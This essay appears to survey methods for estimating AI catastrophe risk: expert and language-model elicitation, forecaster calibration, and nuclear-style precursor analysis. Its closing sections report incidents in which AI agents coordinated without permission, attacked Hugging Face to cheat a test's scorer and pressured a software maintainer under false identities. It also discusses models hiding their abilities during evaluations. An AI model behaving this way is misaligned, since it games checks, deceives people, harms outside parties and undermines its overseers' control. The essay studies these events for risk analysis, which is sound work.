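AI increased the estimated risk mainly by bringing in more attackers in some scenarios, and by improving their chances of success or raising the damage in others. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* advises against using the exact numbers for decisions and presents them as estimates for critics to improve. Adding up the nine results would not give the total risk from AI-assisted cybercrime, because each scenario had to be narrow enough to estimate.

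Other researchers ask assessors for less precise estimates. Jackson and colleagues describe a version of PRA for AI by Wisakanto and others, in which assessors place each risk in a broad band instead of giving it an exact probability. According to Murray and colleagues, each band spans orders of magnitude. Broad bands avoid false precision when nobody can tell 2% from 4%, but they also hide changes that matter, since a risk may triple and stay in the same band. Rodriguez and colleagues estimate how much AI lowers an attacker's costs at the most expensive steps. Costs are easier to observe than probabilities, but an analyst still has to work out how many more attacks a given saving would cause.

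### Language models in place of experts

SaferAI used language models because it needed thousands of estimates and could not find enough people to make them. It wrote five profiles of imaginary cybersecurity specialists, each with a background and a way of thinking, and gave each profile to a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each copy broke the benchmark task into parts, considered a low and a high answer, checked its first estimate for overconfidence, and then gave a final estimate. A second round made little difference, so SaferAI used only one.

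Of these scenarios, human experts had also estimated only the ransomware one. On that scenario, the language models' probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average and always within 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these gaps multiply, the two panels' estimates of the increase in total harm could differ by more than a factor of ten. The language models also sometimes estimated that an AI system able to solve a harder task would help criminals less, although the models were told that it could also solve all the easier ones. The human experts were more consistent, perhaps because they saw all five tasks side by side.

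Lorenz and Fritz automated the whole Delphi procedure, with language models as both the experts and the mediator that summarizes each round. To test the panel on questions with known answers, they hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores and from descriptions of the agents and the benchmark. Panels of GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean of the other agents' scores. Across three benchmarks, the correlation between estimated and true scores was 0.91 to 0.98.

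The panelists' ranges were much less accurate than their best guesses. The true score fell inside a panelist's "plausible" range in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. A risk model uses the whole range, so inaccurate ranges can distort its results even when the central estimates are good.

The test was also easier than estimating risk. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two, so the panels had depended on knowing roughly how good each agent was. On one benchmark, the largest error came where the hidden agent had outperformed every agent the panel could see, and nearly all forecasts of future AI risk similarly concern systems more capable than any observed so far.

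Comparisons with human panels show the same pattern. In an earlier SaferAI study, two groups of people estimated how often criminals with AI help would succeed in writing malicious software. The two groups differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, while GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by only 5. Lorenz and Fritz used language models to repeat the ice-sheet elicitation that Bamber and colleagues published in 2019. The models' median estimate of sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming was about 65 mm, compared with 120 mm for the human experts. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. The original study may have been in the models' training data, so even these results could overstate the models' ability.

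Language-model panels are easy to rerun, which helps when a question has been misunderstood. Lorenz and Fritz noticed that both of their language-model panels gave ransom figures below the level without AI, so they read the panels' reasoning to find out why. The briefing listed a 30% chance of payment and an average payment of $550,000. Most of the panelists had started from the product of the two, $165,000, but the question was about the amount when a victim does pay. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median at every level of capability. Human experts might have misunderstood the question in the same way, and few analysts could have recalled a whole panel to ask again.

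Five copies of one language model provide less information than five independent experts, however. In the first round, different profiles on the same model gave answers only 2.4 percentage points apart, while the same profile on different models gave answers 4.8 points apart. After mediation, the first gap shrank to 0.5 points, but the second fell only to 4.4. Agreement among the copies therefore shouldn't narrow the final distribution. A panel of models from several developers gives a better idea of the uncertainty.

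A more basic objection is that the estimator is the kind of system whose risk is being estimated. SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to supply the estimates, and the same model's Cybench score helped define the state of the art. If training has given a model a wrong idea of what AI systems can do, that idea will affect every factor in every scenario. Murray and colleagues raise the related worry that if AI systems hide their abilities during benchmark tests, or testers fail to bring those abilities out, the estimates from all the risk models will be too low at once. A system that hid its abilities in tests might also understate the danger when asked for an estimate, which would compound the error.

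These studies offer no evidence that the language models deliberately skewed their answers. Their low estimates are similar to those of the more cautious human experts, some of whom also doubt that hacking puzzles are good evidence about real crime. The possibility of deliberate skewing matters more for loss of control, where the top event is an AI system acting against the people who rely on it. An estimate from that system, like a contractor's safety report on its own work, is useful as a list of arguments that others can check but is a poor basis for the final number.

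### Asking for the total instead

Some researchers ask experts directly about the final outcome instead of using a tree. In a Delphi study of 24 AI risks, a panel of 272 experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10% for 18 of the risks. The study defined catastrophe broadly, so these are not estimates of human extinction or permanent loss of control. The Forecasting Research Institute also asks about outcomes in its 2026 survey of major AI risks.

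Such totals can't be read as the output of a scenario tree, because they don't show which paths an expert considered. An expert who answers 12% may be thinking of one path or twenty, and two experts who give that answer may have quite different paths in mind. Readers therefore can't tell which step experts disagree about, or how much an estimate should change when a test shows that one step has become easier. Totals for separate risks also can't simply be combined, since some of the catastrophes may share causes.

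Asking experts directly for the total has a clear advantage because their answer can include pathways missing from the model. With SaferAI's models, for example, analysts could ask a cybersecurity expert how much damage a given AI system would do in a year. The expert might allow for things the model misses, such as more criminals adopting an attack once it starts to work. It is unclear which method is more accurate, but analysts could use both and investigate any gap between the results, which would teach them more than either figure alone. If a panel's direct estimate is $1 billion but its estimates for the model's factors multiply to $200 million, either the model omits something or the experts haven't thought through what their estimates imply.

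A tree of this kind works best when there is a baseline without AI to compare against. Criminals extorted companies before they had AI, so SaferAI could ask how much AI changes an existing rate. The method has trouble even with misuse if the attack is new. If no amateur has ever attacked a nuclear fuel plant, the baseline number of attackers and attempts is zero, and multiplying it by any amount of AI assistance still gives zero. Biological weapons fall in between. There have been too few attacks to give a reliable rate, but Murray and colleagues point out that the absence of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on it.

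Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control as well, but they note that those scenarios have no baseline because they cannot occur without AI. Experts would have to estimate every step without a known rate to adjust. SaferAI could compare its ransom figures with the $813 million that victims actually paid, but no such total exists for checking a model of AI takeover.

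## Whether AI experts can be scored on AI questions

SaferAI weighted its nine cybersecurity experts equally, so its estimates use no evidence about which of them forecast well. Cooke's method could supply that evidence if analysts had enough AI questions whose answers the experts don't yet know. Many such questions are available because companies release new models every few months and researchers test them on the same benchmarks, but questions that require the same judgment as the steps in a catastrophe tree are harder to find.

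### Candidate calibration questions

| Kind of question | Example | Closest step in a tree |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Best score at year's end on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems | AI can do something dangerous |
| Costs and revenue | Combined revenue of the leading developers | People have strong incentives to build such systems |
| Release dates | Month of a developer's next release | The capability reaches attackers |
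| Incident counts | Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI next year | Misuse causes damage |
| Unpublished safety evaluations | Share of novices who finish lab work with AI help | AI makes one step of an attack easier |

Benchmark questions are the easiest to write, and they resolve within months, but they cover only the start of a path to catastrophe. A benchmark score can show that an AI system can do something, but not that anyone will use it to cause harm or that safeguards will fail. Questions about release dates mostly test who knows a company's plans. Incident counts are closer to actual harm, but AI's share of them is hard to isolate. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, and an expert could forecast next year's total fairly well by extending that trend, without knowing anything about AI.

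Questions about the results of safety evaluations come closest to a step in a tree, provided that experts answer before the results are out. In 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three lab tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. One group had only ordinary internet access, and the other also had AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the results with predictions by 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

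| Novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the lab work but made the least accurate predictions, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant. They overestimated how well novices would do even without AI, so part of their error was about novices rather than AI.

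The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3% among all forecasters and 0.18% among the 15 who had predicted the trial best. That difference is small compared with the spread of all the answers, the middle half of which ran from 0.005% to 1%. Accuracy on the trial question therefore did little to show whose estimate of the outbreak risk to believe, even though the question was closely related to that risk.

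### The record of AI forecasts

Most forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with earlier forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and AI company leaders slightly overestimated it.

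Todd, who expected faster progress than most, forecast a best FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026. AI systems reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven in September 2026. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that earlier that summer, top human and AI forecasters had put the chance of AI solving one during the year at 5%.

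Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far, but the wet-lab forecasters expected too much of AI, and those in an earlier biology study expected too little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports 46 experts' and 22 superforecasters' estimates of when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most chose a date after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

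This error also affects the risk estimate. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached that level. An analyst who relied on the experts' dates would have used a figure near 0.3%, when the experts' own answers implied a risk five times as high. An expert who always expects more from AI would score well on the virology test and badly on the wet-lab trial, so a fair set of calibration questions needs both kinds.

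Todd's comparison can't be used to weight individual experts, because it compares groups using different kinds of forecasts. A calibration score requires the same people to give ranges for the same quantities. The survey in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* came closer to this, with 421 people forecasting 2025. Their median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but they expected three leading developers to have annualized revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

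Some of them also gave 80% ranges. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the true score, depending on the benchmark, while 58% of the revenue ranges contained the true figure. These results are respectable, especially for the benchmarks. But each percentage is the share of people whose range was right on one question, and the survey collected ranges for only seven questions, which is too few to reliably identify which people are well calibrated.

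### The persuasion tournament and its follow-up

Performance weights would change the estimate of extinction risk if good forecasters' views on it differed from other people's. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, can be used to test whether they differed. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and had incentives to be accurate and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

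*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 1%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities that each group had given to the AI results that occurred:

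| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four AI questions. On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, but the superforecasters were closer. They expected hydrogen made with renewable power to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but an analyst could shift the final estimate by choosing which questions to use for weighting. Weights based only on the AI questions would favor the experts, who gave extinction the higher probability, while weights based on the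 hydrogen question would favor the superforecasters.

The correlations between short-run accuracy and forecasts of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. More accurate forecasters did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of extinction risk. Weighting forecasters by accuracy would probably have produced about the same pooled estimate as weighting them equally, while relying on fewer people.

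The test was too weak to show that short-run accuracy is irrelevant to judging extinction risk. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, on which a person could score well without understanding much about AI. Taking the median of many people's forecasts also improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the 0.18 standard deviations separating the tournament's best and worst groups.

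The Forecasting Research Institute plans to repeat this kind of comparison. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a monthly expert panel, through which the institute hopes to learn what the most accurate members believe about other topics. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030.

### Twenty questions with one answer

Suppose an analyst asks two experts whether AI will pass each of 20 milestones next year. AI will pass all 20 if progress is fast and none if it is slow. Expert A thinks fast progress has a 30% chance and gives every milestone 30%. Expert B is almost certain of fast progress and gives every milestone 99%.

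Progress turns out to be fast. Under the yes-or-no version of Cooke's formula, B's calibration score is 0.53 and A's is about 4 in a trillion, so any cutoff would exclude A. If progress had been slow, A would still have scored only 0.00016, because the formula tests whether about six of 20 events given a 30% chance happen, and in this example either none or all of them do. A therefore fails in either case, despite holding a reasonable belief. The 20 questions amount to one event, to which B gave 99% and A gave 30%, so the evidence favors B by 3.3 to 1, while the calibration scores differ by a factor of more than 100 billion.

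Real questions are less tightly linked, but the problem remains. Epoch AI notes that the benchmarks in its survey rise together, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying capability. If an expert's errors on any two questions have a correlation of *r*, then *N* questions reveal as much about whether the expert expects progress too soon or too late as

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent questions. With *r* at 0.5, 20 questions count as 1.9, and no number of them can count as more than two. Adding benchmarks barely helps.

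How strongly the tournament's four AI results favor the experts depends on whether the results were independent. If they were, the experts' forecasts imply a probability of about 1 in 500 for all four together and the superforecasters' imply about 3 in 100,000, which favors the experts by 65 to 1. If a single burst of progress decided all four, their joint probability is that of the least likely result, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The results then favor the experts by less than 4 to 1.

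Todd's comparison also has this weakness. He attributes many of his early misses to one uncertainty, whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Superforecasters who underestimated the pace of progress on a dozen measures may have made only one mistake.

Analysts can get more independent evidence by scoring the same experts over several years, since progress may be faster than they expect in some years and slower in others. Analysts can also ask about differences, such as which of two benchmark scores will rise more or how far AI users will outperform a control group. A general speed-up in AI progress would affect those answers less.

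### Stale questions and interested experts

An AI question can lose its value before anyone scores it. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast the length of software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On May 8, the testing organization METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so anyone who answered after that could have looked up most of the answer.

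Other questions change meaning after they are asked. In its survey, Epoch AI asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could manipulate people, and OpenAI then dropped the category. The makers of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, changed most of the tasks halfway through the forecasting year.

An expert can also miss out on credit for good judgment because of how a question is worded. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes a question on when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. An expert who foresaw that the government would intervene, but not that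 it would do so after release, would get no credit.

Some of the people who know most about AI have a stake in the answers. In Todd's comparison, company leaders predicted the speed of AI progress better than most, but they sell the technology and see models before the public does. A developer's employees can influence the release dates they forecast. Researchers and campaigners who have built careers around AI risk also have a stake, as do people known for dismissing it.

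Cooke designed his scores to reward honesty. They may do this for the calibration questions, but they can't for the probability of catastrophe if nobody will ever score that answer. An expert could get a large weight by forecasting benchmarks honestly and then slant their estimate of that probability. Analysts can at least disclose each expert's interests and recalculate the result without the experts who have the most to gain.

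### Good at timing, good at judging danger

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether near-term questions could settle the argument about extinction from AI. It brought together 11 domain experts who were very worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read, debated and looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. This is called an adversarial collaboration, because opponents design the test together.

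The two camps barely converged. The worried camp's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The participants' answers implied that resolving one of the top cruxes would narrow the gap by about 5%, or 1 of the roughly 20 percentage points between the camps.

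The skeptics and the worried group gave similar probabilities, 90% and 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Their estimates of catastrophe still differed by a factor of more than 150. Even if forecasts of when AI reaches that level scored perfectly, an analyst couldn't have used those scores to decide which group to trust about what happens next.

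The groups did disagree about the timing of later steps. The median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the skeptics. That forecast can't serve as a calibration question, and the disagreement rested partly on starting assumptions. The skeptics expected the world to keep changing slowly, while the worried group pointed out that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction. Someone with either view could be excellent at forecasting benchmarks. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 did about as well on benchmarks as people who expected it later.

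One commenter on the collaboration argued that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that an argument is weak. That seemed more convincing in 2023 than it does now, because superforecasters have since done poorly at predicting the speed of AI progress. But those predictions were about capabilities, not extinction, so their errors don't show that the worried group is right about extinction.

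Good technical forecasts don't guarantee good political ones. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a scenario for 2026 that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Its technical predictions, such as chatbots developing into agents, mostly held up, but its political and cultural ones, such as the internet splitting into separate ideological networks, mostly didn't. A catastrophe tree needs both kinds of forecast because its later steps depend on how governments and the public respond.

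### Conditional trees

The institute also developed a more systematic way to search for informative questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would substantially change their probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen.

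The value of a question depends on how likely each answer is and how much it would change the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 2% chance. A dramatic event with a 1% chance would raise that estimate to 20%, and its absence would lower it to about 1.8%. An ordinary event with a 50% chance would raise the estimate to 3%, and its absence would lower it to 1%. The estimate would move by an average of 0.36 percentage points for the dramatic event and 1 point for the ordinary one, so the question about the ordinary event is more informative.

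McCaslin and colleagues expressed each value as a percentage of what the forecaster would learn from knowing the final outcome:

| Question | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffective, by 2050 | 6.3% |
| AI systems take away many people's assets, votes or freedom of movement, by 2030 | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the method behind current AI | 1.7% |
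| Developers must spend over $5 million disabling a power-seeking AI, by 2050 | 1.6% |
| Best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites | 0.3% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. That ratio is rough because it comes from eight forecasters, and the process took a lot of work. The superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, while the experts were more interested in AI's capabilities and whether developers could control its goals.

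Most of the top questions would be poor tests of calibration because they concern rare events, some of which are decades away. These questions help to decide how far an estimate should move after an event, whereas calibration questions help to decide whose estimate to use. The revenue question is an exception because it has a new answer every year, though that answer depends heavily on the pace of AI progress.

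### Which steps experts could be scored on today

| Step in a tree | Can analysts score experts on it today? |
|---|---|
| AI can perform a dangerous task | Yes, using benchmarks and unpublished evaluations |
| Developers have incentives to build it | Partly, using revenue and spending |
| AI helps people carry out real attacks | Partly, using controlled trials and crime figures |
| AI systems pursue power against their developers' wishes | Partly, using unpublished tests, but tests may not match behavior after release |
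| Governments respond in time | Partly, but relevant decisions are few and hard to define |
| Safeguards fail against a far more capable AI | No |
| People permanently lose control | No |

Most steps need conditional estimates, which are harder to score. The institute's panel expects cybercrime losses of $50 billion in 2028 if AI progress is rapid and $35 billion if it is slow. At most one of those conditions will come true, so at least one of the two estimates can never be scored.

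Games offer a partial solution. Alexander says the institute uses Freeciv, a strategy game, to test AI forecasters on conditional questions. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on, so they can observe the outcome with and without the change. Human experts could take the same test, although it would measure conditional reasoning rather than knowledge of AI.

An analyst could use performance weights for the steps that have good calibration questions and equal weights for the rest. That choice can change the result more than the weights themselves do. In an invented example, one expert earned a weight of 0.8 on questions about AI capabilities, and another earned 0.2.

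| | Capability arrives | Catastrophe if it does | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| Second expert | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.090 |
| Equal weights on the experts' totals | | | 0.054 |
| Performance weights on the experts' totals | | | 0.032 |
| Performance weights on step 1, equal weights on step 2 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.125 |

If skill at forecasting capabilities carries over to judging danger, the combined estimate is about 3%. If the two skills are entirely separate, it is 12.5%. This is higher than either expert's own estimate because it combines the first expert's confidence that the capability will arrive with half of the second expert's estimate of the danger that follows. Nobody has tested which assumption is right, so an analyst who uses performance weights for AI should publish both figures.

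## Learning from AI incidents and near misses

Nobody can score experts' estimates for the last steps of a catastrophe tree, because those steps have never happened. Smaller failures do happen, and safety engineers call the ones that complete part of the same path precursors. Nuclear regulators have a method for estimating a probability from a precursor, and two AI incidents from July 2026 show how far this method applies to AI.

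### Scoring a near miss

According to *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004), the NRC set up its precursor program in the summer of 1979, shortly after Three Mile Island and a year after the Lewis panel recommended the idea. An analyst maps an event reported by a plant onto the plant's event trees and fault trees, marks everything that failed as failed, and calculates how likely core damage was from that point. Equipment that worked during the event keeps its ordinary failure probability, because it might have failed.

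In the thruster example, propellant keeps flowing only if two valves both stay open, and each has a 0.125 probability of staying open. If valve 1 sticks open and valve 2 closes properly, there is no accident, but the event scores 0.125, eight times the 0.016 probability before the shutdown.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) distinguishes two cases. If something has started an accident sequence, such as a loss of outside power, the score is the conditional core damage probability (CCDP), as in the valve example. If equipment was merely out of order for a while, the score is the increase over the plant's usual core damage probability (CDP) for that period:

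ΔCDP = CCDP − CDP

An event is generally a precursor if its score is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if its score is at least one in a thousand. In 2002, the Davis-Besse plant had a degraded reactor vessel head, and debris might also have blocked its emergency cooling. The NRC scored the combination at six in a thousand.

NASA also uses precursors to look for errors in its risk models. *An Accident Precursor Analysis Process Tailored for NASA Space Systems* treats a mismatch between the model and the faults that occur as an early sign of underappreciated risk. Analysts following NASA's (2011) handbook for this work consider what the same fault could do in other circumstances. For example, foam that comes off harmlessly during one Shuttle flight might hit the wing during another.

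### Adding incidents into a rate

An analyst can estimate an accident rate by adding up the scores and dividing by the operating time. Suppose a group of reactors has three incidents in 500 reactor-years, with scores of 0.01, 0.002 and 0.0005. The scores add up to 0.0125 expected accidents, and dividing by 500 reactor-years gives a rate of one accident per 40,000 reactor-years.

This sum can count the same risk twice. In 1,000 thruster shutdowns, exactly one valve should stick about 219 times. Scoring each of those events at 0.125 gives 27 expected accidents, but the correct figure is about 16. An accident requires both valves to stick, so the sum counts it once as a valve 1 failure that gets worse and again as a valve 2 failure that gets worse. Scoring only valve 1 failures avoids this. There should be 125 of them, including those in which valve 2 also sticks, and 125 × 0.125 is about 16.

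Scoring incidents separately can also make the total too low. If two safety pumps are each out of order for three months, and the outages overlap by six weeks, the plant is most vulnerable during those six weeks. The NRC therefore analyzes the overlap as one event and the remaining time separately. It also checks whether its model already includes downtime for planned pump maintenance, to avoid counting it twice.

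The first report covered 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. From these, analysts estimated one case of severe core damage per 430 reactor-years, which is nearly 12 times the rate of actual meltdowns worldwide up to 2012. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the precursor estimate looks too high for reactors in general. Double counting may be part of the reason, and reactors also became safer. The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was already one-fourteenth as high.

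### "Almost happened" and "did not happen"

Without a calculation like this, people's reactions to a near miss depend on how they describe it. Barrett and Baum cite research by Dillon and colleagues (2014) showing that people tend to lower their estimate of the future risk if they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and raise it if they see a disaster that almost happened.

Analysts can make the same mistake with Bayes' rule if they record only the outcome. Suppose an AI developer expects its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) to try something dangerous in 2% of test runs and its safeguards to fail in 10% of those cases, so it expects harm in 0.2% of runs. In the next 50 runs, agents try something dangerous five times, and the safeguards stop them every time.

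| What the analyst records | Prior | New data | New estimate of harm per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | 1 harmful run in 500 | No harm in 50 runs | 0.18% |
| Each step | 1 attempt in 50 runs; 1 safeguard failure in 10 attempts | 5 attempts in 50 runs; no safeguard failures | 0.40% |

The second analyst's estimate doubles because attempts were much more common than expected, which outweighs the favorable evidence about the safeguards. If there had been only one attempt, as expected, both analysts would have estimated 0.18%. So a near miss should raise the estimate only if such incidents are more frequent, or get further, than the tree implied.

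### Two incidents in July 2026

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skills and meant each agent to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages without permission, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents attacked it mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. The test's makers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be hacked in the required way, so many agents had impossible tasks.

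The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven AI models. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, so the agents did not escape containment.

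| Step in a loss-of-control tree | Hugging Face break-in | AISI test |
|---|---|---|
| AI knowingly breaks its instructions | Yes, on a large scale | Partly; the instructions did not forbid these actions |
| AI gets past technical containment | Yes | Not tested, since internet access was allowed |
| AI systems cooperate without permission | Yes, about 1,200 agents | A little; later agents reused what earlier ones had left |
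| AI deceives people | Rarely; false records were meant for an automated scorer | Attempted |
| AI keeps control after people respond | Partly | No; all runs ended within an hour of the alert |
| AI gains lasting power over people | No evidence | No evidence |

The Hugging Face incident provides some evidence about whether people can correct misbehaving AI systems. Agents had been exchanging messages in June. After their activity caused an outage on July 4, OpenAI replaced the affected system, which erased the messages, and allowed new runs on July 7. By July 8, agents were messaging each other again. OpenAI had removed one opportunity, but the agents still tended to look for others. An analyst should therefore give less credit for fixing one fault than for changing how the agents behave.

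Neither incident provides much evidence about the last row of the table. The agents were trying to pass a test, and neither report describes any attempt to keep power after the test ended.

Sattison suggests that if an important event doesn't fit anywhere in the risk model, the model may be inadequate. By that standard, the Hugging Face incident exposes a gap in ASI-PATH, which follows a single "seed" AI as it improves itself. In the incident, many agents of limited ability together achieved things that none of them would probably have achieved alone. Carlsmith's fourth premise concerns deployed systems, but most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Both trees need a branch for groups of agents running inside a developer.

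### How close the incidents came

To score how close either incident came to catastrophe, an analyst would need probabilities for all the further steps that didn't happen. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates such probabilities for nuclear accidents from models of each plant and long records of equipment failures. AI researchers have no agreed figures, so they rely on impressions.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, gave a personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). To Cotra, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Cotra cited the number of agents, their willingness to take risks for one another, the ambition of their projects and their attempts to falsify records. Cotra thought another jump of that size could lead agents to set up a hidden and lasting presence inside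 an AI company. A commenter offered a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete a task and found cooperation and concealment useful.

The probability that an incident would have led to catastrophe depends on how likely the remaining steps were, as well as on how many it completed. Suppose a path has six steps and an incident completes three. If each remaining step has a 50% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of completing the path is 1 in 8. If each has a 5% chance, it is 1 in 8,000. Two people could therefore agree on everything that happened at Hugging Face and still give estimates that differ by a factor of 1,000.

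The score also depends on what stopped the incident. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. METR doesn't know why. If a fixed limit ended those runs, the attack could not have lasted much longer anyway, but if something unrelated shut them down, luck played a bigger part. In the AISI test, a person stopped the worst attempt, and AISI says that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

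It isn't clear how many incidents to count. AISI lists 19 unauthorized actions in 10 runs, but most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. In the Hugging Face incident, if an analyst gave each of the 700 attacking agents a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to catastrophe and added these up, the total would be 70%. But nearly all the agents were copies of the same model working together on the same attack, so they are much closer to one incident than to 700.

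### Why the data are weak

**Selective reporting.** The law requires American nuclear plants to report safety failures, and the NRC keeps inspectors at every plant, so Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". Analysts went through about 19,400 reports to find the first 169 precursors. In AI, the public mostly learns about incidents that a developer or tester has noticed and decided to publish. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. The number of published incidents could double just because companies are looking harder or hiding less.

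Even a detailed investigation can leave out information needed to build a tree. METR's agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions and activity up to July 13. It excluded whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where its report notes otherwise. METR also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the agents' records, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR worried that the model's summaries were too charitable.

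Agents may misbehave more often in tests than in ordinary use because testers remove safeguards and set very hard tasks. Agents may also behave differently if they think nothing is real. Anthropic found that, in a series of incidents, Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. AISI could not say for certain when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and the evidence from its first analysis was mixed. If a model attacked just as often after testers told it that the target was real, a mistaken belief that the target was not real would be a less likely explanation, though the model might not believe the testers.

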